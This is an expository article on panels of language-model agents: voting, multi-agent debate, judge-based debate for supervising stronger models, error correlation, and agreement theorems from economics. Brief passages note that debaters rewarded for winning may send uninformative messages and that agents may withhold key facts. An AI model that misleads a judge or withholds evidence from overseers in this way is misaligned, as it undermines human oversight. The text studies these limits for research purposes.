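# Debate, voting and divided evidence among language-model agents, and what their disagreement means

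## How panels of language models answer questions

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, guided by patterns in its training data. It may answer the same question differently a second time. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this variation by running several instances of a model, or several different models, on one question and combining the results. Each running instance, with its own instructions and its own text to read, is an *agent*, and the agents that answer one question together are a *panel*. The idea behind panels is much older than language models. If several people estimate a quantity and their mistakes are unrelated, averaging their estimates partly cancels the mistakes.

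Panels come in a few standard designs, which differ in what each agent can read and what it can send to the others. Agents may vote without any contact, debate by reading one another's answers, or argue in front of a judge who decides. A designer can also give each agent different documents, so that no single agent has all the facts available to the panel. A word problem adapted from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) can illustrate how these designs work. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are in it? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

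### Voting

The standard voting procedure comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The experimenter prompts one model to reason before it answers, draws many separate responses, discards the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. If three agents work on the gem problem and return 595, 225 and 595, the vote gives 595, regardless of how the second agent reached 225.

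Voting assumes that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. It greatly improved accuracy on the models of the time. With 40 responses per question, PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school math word problems. The method needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Probability forecasts are usually averaged instead.

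### Debate

In the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, each agent first answers alone. The program then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This step can be repeated for any number of rounds. Most of their experiments used two rounds and three agents, all running gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023.

In the paper's transcript of the gem problem, one agent set up its equation wrongly and reached 225 by trial and error, while the other computed 595 and kept that answer throughout. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected the number of rubies to 140 but then subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. After one more exchange, it reached 595. A vote between the two original answers would have tied, but the exchange brought the agents to agreement. It did so without adding any outside fact, since the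 first agent had everything it needed to compute 595 from the start.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a vote as a debate with zero rounds, so the two can be compared by taking the agents' most common answer before and after they talk. In the 2023 experiments, debate raised accuracy on grade-school problems to 85%, from 77% for a single agent, but Choi and colleagues found that voting alone explains most of such gains. They also treat the pattern of communication as a separate choice. Each agent may read the responses of all the others or of only a few neighbours, or a central agent may collect all the responses and write the update.

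Prompt wording also matters. Du and colleagues found that prompts encouraging agents to hold on to their own solutions slowed convergence but improved the final answers. They also saw panels settle on a wrong answer and affirm it with confidence. Moving toward other agents' answers without new evidence that justifies the move is usually called *herding*.

### Debate before a judge

"Debate" also names an older procedure with a different purpose. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a way for a person or a weaker model to supervise a stronger model. A judge reads the debaters' arguments and gives the verdict, so the debaters need not persuade each other.

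In a recent version of debate, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes an answer, and a critic reads it and records whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches, without seeing each other's speech from the same round. A weaker model, the judge, reads the transcript and marks the proposer's answer as correct or incorrect. On the gem problem, the proposer might defend 560, and the critic might object that twice 140 is 280, not 245. The judge then only has to check one multiplication, which is easier than solving the problem. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has the proposer and its speeches but no critic.

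What the judge can read matters a great deal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), as in several earlier experiments, only the debaters could see the whole story. Debate can help in that setting simply because the debaters show the judge passages it could not otherwise read. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the full problem and the full answer, so any gain had to come from better checking. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The score averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The three pairings that improved included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The other two pairings, both of open-weight models, showed no effect.

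The pairings' results differed according to whether the critic distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did, and whether the judge checked the criticism or only summarised it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which suggests that one independent critique accounts for most of the effect.

Other results with model judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's score as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. One possible reason is the debaters' incentives, which Chen, Niu and colleagues analyse as a game in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025). A debater rewarded only for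 winning has no built-in reason to send informative messages, and agents rewarded for agreeing may drop a disagreement that would have helped.

### What makes agents differ

These procedures achieve nothing if all the agents give the same answer for the same reasons. Differences between agents can come from four sources, some more useful than others.

The simplest way to make agents' answers differ is random sampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely piece. When the agents share weights and prompt, sampling is the only source of difference, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out. In the gem problem, one sampled answer uses an equation and another uses subtraction. Increasing the randomness does little by itself. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and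 Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open-weight models and found that giving the agents on a panel different temperatures changed voting accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

Prompts can also assign each agent a different role, such as mathematician or doctor. Du and colleagues saw accuracy on a multiple-choice exam benchmark rise from 71.1% to 74.2% with such roles. In contrast, Ferreira and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy, and that the most redundant trios lowered it most, by 7.3 points on common-sense questions. But their personas were deliberately outlandish, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the result may not apply to sensible professional roles. Small models may also handle any role less well than large ones do.

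The agents may instead run on different weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model. Two companies train on partly different text, so their models may have stored different facts and picked up different habits. Du and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on only 20 word problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard solved 11 alone, and the two solved 17 in debate. Chen and colleagues estimated the room for improvement on a harder task, in which models look for errors in model-written responses. Someone who always knew which of two models to believe would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. No real procedure always picks the right model, so these figures are upper limits.

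Finally, the agents can read different evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that gives some documents to every agent and each of the others to only one agent. Documents given to every agent are *shared evidence*. A document given to one agent is *private evidence* until that agent passes it on. Suppose the gem problem had left out the number of diamonds, and a separate inventory gave it. An agent with only one of the two texts could not answer. The texts are *complementary evidence* because together they support a better answer than either does alone.

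Sampling a model repeatedly or assigning its copies different roles can help because one answer may include a stored fact that another missed. But copies of one model with the same documents cannot supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the documents. A model with different weights can supply it if it learned that fact, and so can an agent whose documents contain it. One advantage of varying the documents in research is that the experimenter knows exactly which agent could read what, whereas one can only guess at what models with different weights know.

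### Error correlation

How much a panel gains from pooling depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose *n* agents each give a probability for some event. An agent's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The variance *s*² of an agent's errors over many questions measures how widely they scatter. The correlation *r* between two agents' errors is near 1 when they are wrong on the same questions, in the same direction and to a similar degree, and 0 when their errors have no linear relation.

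Assume that all agents have the same *s*² and all pairs the same *r*. The error of the average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. Its variance therefore contains *n* variances of size *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of size *rs*², all divided by *n*². That simplifies to

variance of the average = *s*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*).

As *n* grows, the first term approaches zero and the expression approaches *rs*². *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula by splitting each agent's error into a part shared by all agents and a part specific to that agent. The correlation *r* is then the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging reduces only the individual part. The table gives the error variance of the average as a percentage of one agent's error variance.

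| Error correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

At *r* = 0.9, going from three agents to thirty removes another three points, while keeping three agents and lowering *r* to 0.3 removes forty. Votes behave similarly. If a model tends to take 35 off the emeralds, thirty copies of it will mostly vote for 560. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the formula to the fraction of agents that answer correctly and concludes that adding agents does not guarantee a more reliable majority when the correlation stays positive.

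Forecasters knew about this problem long before language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with positively correlated errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources. When *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same error correlation *r*, that number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

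Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly errors correlate among 15 open-weight models on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Errors in two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.10 independent agents. The correlation between draws from different models was 0.591, at which thirty agents would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. In practice, panels of thirty copies reduced a single agent's typical error by a median of 1.7%. All the models were small or mid-sized and ran without extended reasoning, so these results may not apply to the large models of late 2026.

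Larger commercial models, at least older ones, have shown the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the prediction platform Metaculus, giving them only each question and its background text. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three models with that correlation leaves about 85% of the error variance.

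The formula accounts for the scatter of the agents' errors but not for a bias they all share. Each of the three commercial models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove that bias. The formula also assumes that the agents are equally good. Adding a bad forecaster can lower a panel's correlation and still make the panel less accurate.

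Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on any single question, the answers from copies of a model scatter independently around that model's typical answer. The copies' errors correlate across questions because the typical answer is wrong, by more on some questions than on others. Sampling more answers gives a more precise estimate of the typical answer but does not bring it closer to the truth. Three rounds of debate cut the spread among five agents' answers by 93% but left their shared error practically unchanged. Close agreement at the end of a debate is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right.

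### Two open questions

If agents make the same mistakes partly because they read the same documents, giving them different documents should lower *r*. Li and colleagues argue for this. But an agent that reads less will usually forecast worse, which raises *s*². If *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in a panel of three, the panel's average forecast becomes more accurate only if each agent's error variance rises by less than 75%. Agents can make up for the narrower reading by sharing their private evidence, but they can also fail to mention the fact that matters. Human groups often do this in "hidden profile" tasks, where the shared facts favour a wrong option. Experiments therefore first need to test whether dividing the evidence beats debate or voting over the same evidence. A fair test also needs a single agent that reads everything, since such an agent loses nothing to narrow reading or poor communication.

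The second question is what an outside observer can infer from a disagreement within a panel. Say one agent answers 595 to the gem problem and another answers 575. Both may have read the same text, and one of them made an arithmetic mistake. Or the second agent may also have read a note saying that 20 emeralds are missing. That would be an *informational disagreement*, one that arises because the agents hold different evidence or knowledge, and the sensible response is to ask for the note rather than count votes. Agents can also seem to differ when one only restates the other's case. Such a *paraphrase* adds no evidence and no new inference. An observer cannot tell from the two totals alone whether the agents differ because of a mistake or because of a note that only one of them read. To find out, the observer has to know what each agent could read, or get the agents to say what their answers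 are based on.

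## What disagreement means between ideal reasoners

Much of the work on disagreement in economics and statistics concerns an idealised reasoner who never makes a mistake. This reasoner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives an event before seeing any evidence, and uses the rules of probability to revise it to a *posterior* once evidence arrives. No language model works this way, but the ideal case provides a baseline for real panels of language models because ideal reasoners can disagree only if they have different priors or different evidence.

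### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Having the same prior means they would give the same probabilities if they had seen the same evidence. *Common knowledge* means each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

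Aumann's own counterexample, retold here with cards, shows that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks how probable it is that the card is either the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Ann's posterior is 1/2, and Bob knows this because it would also be 1/2 if the card were high. Bob has ruled out the 4, so his posterior is 1/3, and Ann can work that out because she knows the card is low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the posteriors to be common knowledge. Bob thinks the card might be the 3, and in that case Ann would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

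Suppose they now tell each other their estimates. Bob announces 1/3, so both know that the card is not the 4. If Ann had learned that the card was high, she would now know it was the 3 and would announce 0. Her estimate stays at 1/2 instead, and when she announces it, Bob learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short. If Ann's posterior is common knowledge, there is a set of situations that neither person can publicly rule out, and Ann's posterior is the same number whatever she has observed within that set. The probability of the event within the whole set is the average of her posteriors over her possible observations, so it must be that number too. The same argument applies to Bob, and the event has only one probability within the set, so the two posteriors are equal.

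When ideal reasoners with a common prior disagree, they must have different information. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that differences in probability should always come from differences in information. Aumann also noticed that real people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions have something close to a common prior, but random sampling can still lead them to different answers. Models from different companies may not share a prior at all. A disagreement between language models is evidence of different information only to the extent that an observer can rule out these other causes.

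### Exchanging estimates

Two people can reach common knowledge of each other's posteriors by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, considered two people who take turns announcing their posteriors and revise them after each announcement. If the two have a common prior and each has finitely many possible observations, they agree after finitely many steps, without having to reveal their evidence. Each revises by inferring what the other must have seen to announce that posterior, rather than by compromising.

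Two rational people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of steps and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite sequence of estimates could come from two perfectly rational people, unless one claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of its examples, the two speakers announce 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4, because each repetition has ruled out some of the possible observations.

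An observer who sees only the estimates therefore cannot tell whether the speakers are reasoning well. If the speakers repeat their estimates and then change them, they may be herding, or they may have drawn a correct inference from the fact that the others had not changed theirs.

### Two agents at 0.7

The same pair of estimates can support different conclusions, depending on how the agents' evidence is related. Suppose the prior is even and two agents each report a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that their evidence is independent given the answer, meaning that once the answer is known, one agent's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. An ideal reasoner then multiplies the odds and gets 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. If both agents instead read the same document, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.7.

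Averaging the two reports gives 0.7 in both cases, which is correct for the shared document but too cautious for the independent ones. Multiplying the odds would be too confident for the shared document, because it counts that document twice. Whoever combines the reports cannot tell from the numbers alone which method is right, and has to know how the agents' evidence overlaps.

The meaning of a disagreement also depends on whether the agents saw the same evidence. If one agent reports 0.7 and the other 0.3 from independent documents, the evidence cancels and the pooled probability is 0.5. If they read the same document and share a prior, at least one of them misread it, and they should read it again.

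An estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One tosses it once, sees heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it once, sees tails, and puts the chance at 1/3. Pooling the two tosses gives 1/2. But three heads and one tail would also give an estimate of 2/3, and one head and three tails would also give 1/3. If the first person had tossed once and the second four times, the pooled answer would be 3/7 rather than 1/2. Ideal reasoners can eventually work out which case they are in by trading estimates, but they would know at once if they also reported the number of tosses.

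### Two bits

In the second example, two agents agree immediately but don't learn the answer. Each holds a bit, a 0 or a 1 drawn at random, and the question is whether the bits differ. An agent that sees only its own bit gives a probability of 0.5 whichever bit it holds, so exchanging estimates tells neither agent anything about the other's bit. If either agent shared its bit, the other would know the answer. Agreement can do more damage when the shared facts favour a wrong option, as in hidden-profile tasks.

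Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that agents can agree on an estimate that differs from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. They also proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that a small change to the prior usually removes them. Suppose each bit is a 1 with probability 0.51 rather than 0.5. An agent that holds a 1 now puts the chance that the two bits differ at 0.49, while an agent that holds a 0 puts it at 0.51. The first announcement therefore reveals the bit, and the other agent then knows the answer. But this works only if both agents know the exact prior and report exact numbers. If an agent rounds its estimate to 0.5, the estimate no longer reveals its bit. It is much safer for real agents to pass on their evidence than to rely on others inferring it from small differences in their estimates.

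### Substitutes and complements

The documents and the bits differ in how having one piece of evidence changes the value of the other. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, measure the value of evidence by how much it improves a particular decision. Two pieces are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. For a commuter wondering about rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, which the commuter can tell only by knowing both.

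Suppose the decision in the examples above is a forecast, measured by its expected squared error. With an even prior and no evidence, that error is 0.25. Suppose also that each document points to the right answer 70% of the time. The table shows how much the first piece of evidence reduces the error and how much further the second reduces it.

| What the two agents hold | First piece | Second piece |
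|---|---|---|
| The same document | 0.040 | 0 |
| Independent documents | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| One random bit each | 0 | 0.250 |

The documents are substitutes, even when they are independent, and the bits are complements.

Real documents are often partly substitutes and partly complements. Chen and Waggoner construct two signals that both contain the same complete fact, while each contains a different half of a second fact. Neither half is useful without the other. If the first fact matters more to the decision, the signals are substitutes as wholes. But once both agents know the first fact, only the two halves remain, and those are complements. Chen and Waggoner also looked for non-trivial evidence that would be substitutes for every decision, with largely negative results. A designer therefore cannot sort documents into substitutes and complements without knowing what the panel has to decide.

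Whether information is a substitute or a complement also affects the incentive to share it. In Chen and Waggoner's model of a prediction market, traders profit by moving the price towards the eventual outcome. They rush to reveal information that is a strong substitute for what others know, but wait as long as possible to reveal strongly complementary information, because it becomes more valuable after others have revealed theirs. Agents rewarded individually might have the same reason to hold back the facts that a panel most needs to combine.

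### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that if two ideal reasoners hold substitutes and nearly agree, both are close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence, no matter how they reached agreement or how little evidence they exchanged. The theorem requires a strict version of substitutes, called rectangle substitutes, which must hold after any partial exchange as well as at the start. This requirement rules out the mixed documents described above. If the condition fails only slightly, the guarantee weakens only slightly.

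The theorem concerns agreement on average over all the evidence the agents might have received. The two agents at 0.7 do not agree in this sense before talking. They give the same number 58% of the time and are 0.4 apart the rest of the time, and they only happen to match on this question. Their reports can therefore agree while the pooled estimate is 0.845, even though their independent documents are substitutes. Once they exchange reports, both move to 0.845 and then agree in the sense the theorem requires. The agents with the bits agree in every possible case, but the theorem does not cover them because they hold complements.

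In this guarantee, "accurate" means close to the pooled estimate, so a pair with misleading documents can be accurate in this sense and still be wrong. The bound is also very loose. By the formula of Frongillo and colleagues, two reasoners must typically be within about 0.00006 of each other to guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate. Actual exchanges may do far better than this worst case, but matching after rounding falls far short of the agreement the bound requires.

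### Agreement without perfect reasoning

All these results assume perfect reasoners who know the correct prior. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced that assumption with conversation calibration, a property that someone could check from a track record. If the second party in a conversation is calibrated in this way, then among all the questions on which the first party last said 0.3 and the second replied 0.6, the event happens 60% of the time. The second party's replies must match the frequency of the event for every other pair of numbers too. Ideal reasoners with a correct prior have this property automatically, but an ordinary prediction algorithm can acquire it by adjusting its replies to past outcomes.

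Over a long enough series of questions, two parties with this property come within a distance ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the questions, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier proved a bound of the same form for ideal reasoners. The bound does not depend on how much either party knows. For a distance of 0.1 on 90% of questions, the limit is 1,000 rounds, while a typical language-model debate has two or three. Conversations may end much sooner than the limit, but the theory does not guarantee that a few rounds are enough.

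Agreement alone does not solve the problem of the two bits, so Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked in *Collaborative Prediction* how accurate the final prediction is. Each party sees only its own evidence and sends only predictions. Their accuracy guarantee requires a "weak learning" condition. Whenever some rule using all the evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's evidence must also beat it, if only slightly. This condition is strictly weaker than the substitutes condition. It holds for linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of evidence, so over many questions the two parties can do about as well as the best linear rule with access to all the evidence. The best linear rule for the two bits always predicts 0.5, so the guarantee holds but is useless there.

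The same paper describes a case in which the best rules are all linear, yet no formula for combining the two parties' initial estimates, including averaging, comes close to the accuracy of a rule with all the evidence. Several rounds of exchange succeed, because each reply depends on what the other party has just said. So when evidence is divided, conversation can be more accurate than a vote, however the votes are counted. But the method requires learning the true outcome after each question in a long series of similar ones, and a panel answering one unfamiliar question has no such record.

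### Many voters, one body of evidence

The third example concerns large panels. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that independence is a strong assumption, because it requires the votes to have nothing in common beyond the truth. Jurors in a trial all hear the same testimony, so their votes depend on that testimony and only indirectly on whether the defendant is guilty.

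More jurors do not help if the testimony is misleading. Suppose a document favours the right answer with probability 0.8, and each agent reads it correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An agent is right if it correctly reads a document that favours the right answer or misreads a misleading one, so its probability of being right is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The table compares a majority vote among agents that share one document with a majority vote among agents that each have their own, equally reliable and independent document.

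| Number of agents | One shared document | A separate document each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 67% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 99% |

With three agents, the two designs barely differ. As the panel grows, the accuracy of the vote on the shared document approaches but cannot exceed 80%, the chance that the document is not misleading, because extra voters can only correct one another's misreadings. A single agent that never misread the document would also be right 80% of the time.

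This calculation overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes that agents misread the document independently. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, as the error correlations found by Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest, and then the vote's accuracy levels off below 80%. The second column treats separate documents as independent, which exaggerates the gain when they repeat one original source, as documents about the same event often do. But "evidence" in this model includes whatever the agents learned in training, so models with different training may exceed the limit even when they read the same document.

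### What discussion cannot add

The *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory, extends this limit from voting to discussion. If someone writes a text based on another text without looking at the original evidence, the new text cannot contain more information about the evidence than the text it came from. Information here means *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. For example, a summary of a summary cannot recover a detail that the first summary left out.

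*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies this to debate. If the agents' first answers come from the evidence and each later round depends only on the previous one, information about the evidence cannot increase on average. Shin lists four conditions for the theorem: the agents share the same weights, they receive the evidence once at the start, each round depends only on the last round's output, and the procedure combines all agents' outputs in the same way. Mixing different models relaxes the first condition. By Shin's account, that may slow the loss of information but does not reverse it while the discussion stays closed.

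The condition that agents see the evidence only once excludes many real debates. If the documents stay in each agent's prompt, an agent can go back in the second round and find a detail that everyone missed in the first. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover debates that show the evidence again in every round. Shin also suggests that long private reasoning by one model loses information with each step, but this extension is doubtful for ordinary language models, which can usually still read the whole prompt, including the documents, while they write. The theorem fits best when agents pass along summaries and no longer have the original documents.

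The theorem measures information about the evidence, not whether the answer is correct. A final yes-or-no vote can carry at most one bit, however long the documents were, but a correct answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one bit. In Shin's experiments, one form of debate kept 88% of the baseline accuracy on 300 scientific claims, while a score for how well the evidence supported the agents' statements fell by 43%. The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about a panel's explanations, but it does not establish that debate makes answers worse. The martingale result of Choi and colleagues, a separate theorem about debate and expected accuracy, rests on its own assumptions.

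In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to the correct answer itself. Suppose one agent can read everything, and a panel's final decision depends only on messages written from that same material. The single agent could in principle write those messages and then decide as the panel would, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the panel's. In experiments that gave single agents and panels equal budgets for reasoning, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at all but the smallest budget. With 500 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for reasoning, it averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two question sets, compared with 38.0% for debate. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and two versions of Gemini 2.5, so the result may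 not hold for the stronger models of late 2026.

This argument compares the panel with an agent that reads everything and uses all of it. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that if a long prompt causes the agent to overlook passages, a panel that divides the reading may do better. *PACE* (2026) adds that the limit may also not apply to tasks that require separate contexts or outside tools. If each agent holds a document that the others lack, the panel can easily beat any one member, and the inequality implies only that it cannot beat an ideal reader of all the documents.

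A deeper reason not to read the inequality as a case against discussion is that it assumes anyone who has a text already knows everything that follows from it. By that assumption, the gem problem contains the answer 595 from the start, and solving it adds no information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this way of counting misses what reasoners with limited computing power gain from their work. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and practice against itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information by what an observer with limited computing power can use, and by their measure computation can create it.

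Discussion can therefore help in the same way as further thought, by working out what the available evidence implies. This is how it helped the agent that first answered 225 to the gem problem. But agents cannot learn about missing emeralds by rechecking their arithmetic if only an unread note mentions them.

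## Debate against voting among copies of one model

Copies of one model that read the same question have little to exchange except their answers and reasoning, so comparing debate with voting among them tests whether discussion itself improves answers. In every experiment in this section, each agent could read the whole question and so had all the evidence that the panel had.

### Seven benchmarks

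Choi and colleagues tested panels of five copies of one model on seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. They used two small open-weight models from 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. The debates ran for two, three or five rounds and ended with a vote. Their layout was all-to-all, sparse (neighbours only) or centralised. The study compared these debates with a vote on the agents' first answers.

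Averaged over the seven tasks, a single Qwen agent scored 72.1%, the best of the nine debate settings scored 73.8%, and the vote scored 76.9%. For Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also needs only five responses, while a debate in which five agents answer once and revise twice needs fifteen.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for one agent, for two rounds of all-to-all debate, and for the vote.

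| Task | Qwen alone | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama alone | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
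| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the better reply | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |

Qwen's result depends heavily on the 100 arithmetic problems. Without them, Qwen's averages for debate and voting are within half a point of each other, while voting still leads debate by more than two points for Llama.

Where debate beat voting, the margin was mostly small. With Qwen, debate got 8 more questions right out of 300 on common sense and 3 more out of 272 on medicine. It also led by two questions on formal logic, but the paper's second table gives a lower debate score, 52.4%, which would put debate behind voting. With Llama, debate led by one question on formal logic. On the task of choosing the better of two replies, scores were near 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

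Longer debates did not help. In the all-to-all layout, Qwen's average fell to 71.1% after three rounds and 70.5% after five, below a single agent's average.

The scoring method can change whether debate or voting comes out ahead. Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format that a program could find. On grade-school maths, debate then scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. When they used Du and colleagues' scoring method instead, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Some of the advantage that earlier papers reported for debate may therefore come from a program failing to read correct answers.

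Smaller tests with larger models gave similar results. On grade-school maths, copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by voting and at most 94.0% by debate. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and one round of debate were within one point of each other on all four tasks. The paper also tested agents it calls heterogeneous, which were all copies of Qwen2.5-7B given different roles, such as doctor or programmer. Voting scored higher on maths (93.7% to 89.0%), and debate scored higher on medicine (84.2% to 82.4%). That test does not show how a panel of models with different weights would do.

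### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of an agent. The agent has a positive weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. With a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 0.6. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. To respond, the agent draws one set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over both draws, its chance of giving the right answer equals its belief, 0.6. Weights of 30 and 20 would give the same belief, but new answers would move it less.

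In each round, the agent counts how often each answer appears in the responses it reads, including its own last one, and adds the counts to its weights. Bayes' rule gives this update if each response is an independent draw from the same unknown probabilities.

Let *a* be the weight on the right answer and *S* the total weight, so that the belief is *p* = *a*/*S*. The agent reads *n* responses. The theorem requires that the average belief of the agents that wrote them also equals *p*. The expected number of right answers among the responses is then *np*, and the agent's expected new belief is

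(*a* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, so a round of debate may raise or lower it but does not change it on average.

If the agent with weights 3 and 2 reads the answers of five peers, each right with probability 0.6, then on average three are right and two are wrong. Adding these counts to its weights gives 6 and 4, so its expected belief is still 0.6. A single debate can change the belief substantially, though. It rises to 0.8 if all five peers are right, which happens 8% of the time, and falls to 0.3 if none is right, which happens 1% of the time.

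The theorem concerns one agent's belief, and the panel's vote can become less accurate even when that belief stays the same on average. If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one all-to-all exchange, the five agents have identical beliefs because they have all counted the same answers. Averaged over the possible counts, the chance of a right majority is then 66.7%. Each agent is still as accurate on average, but the agents are now more likely to be wrong together.

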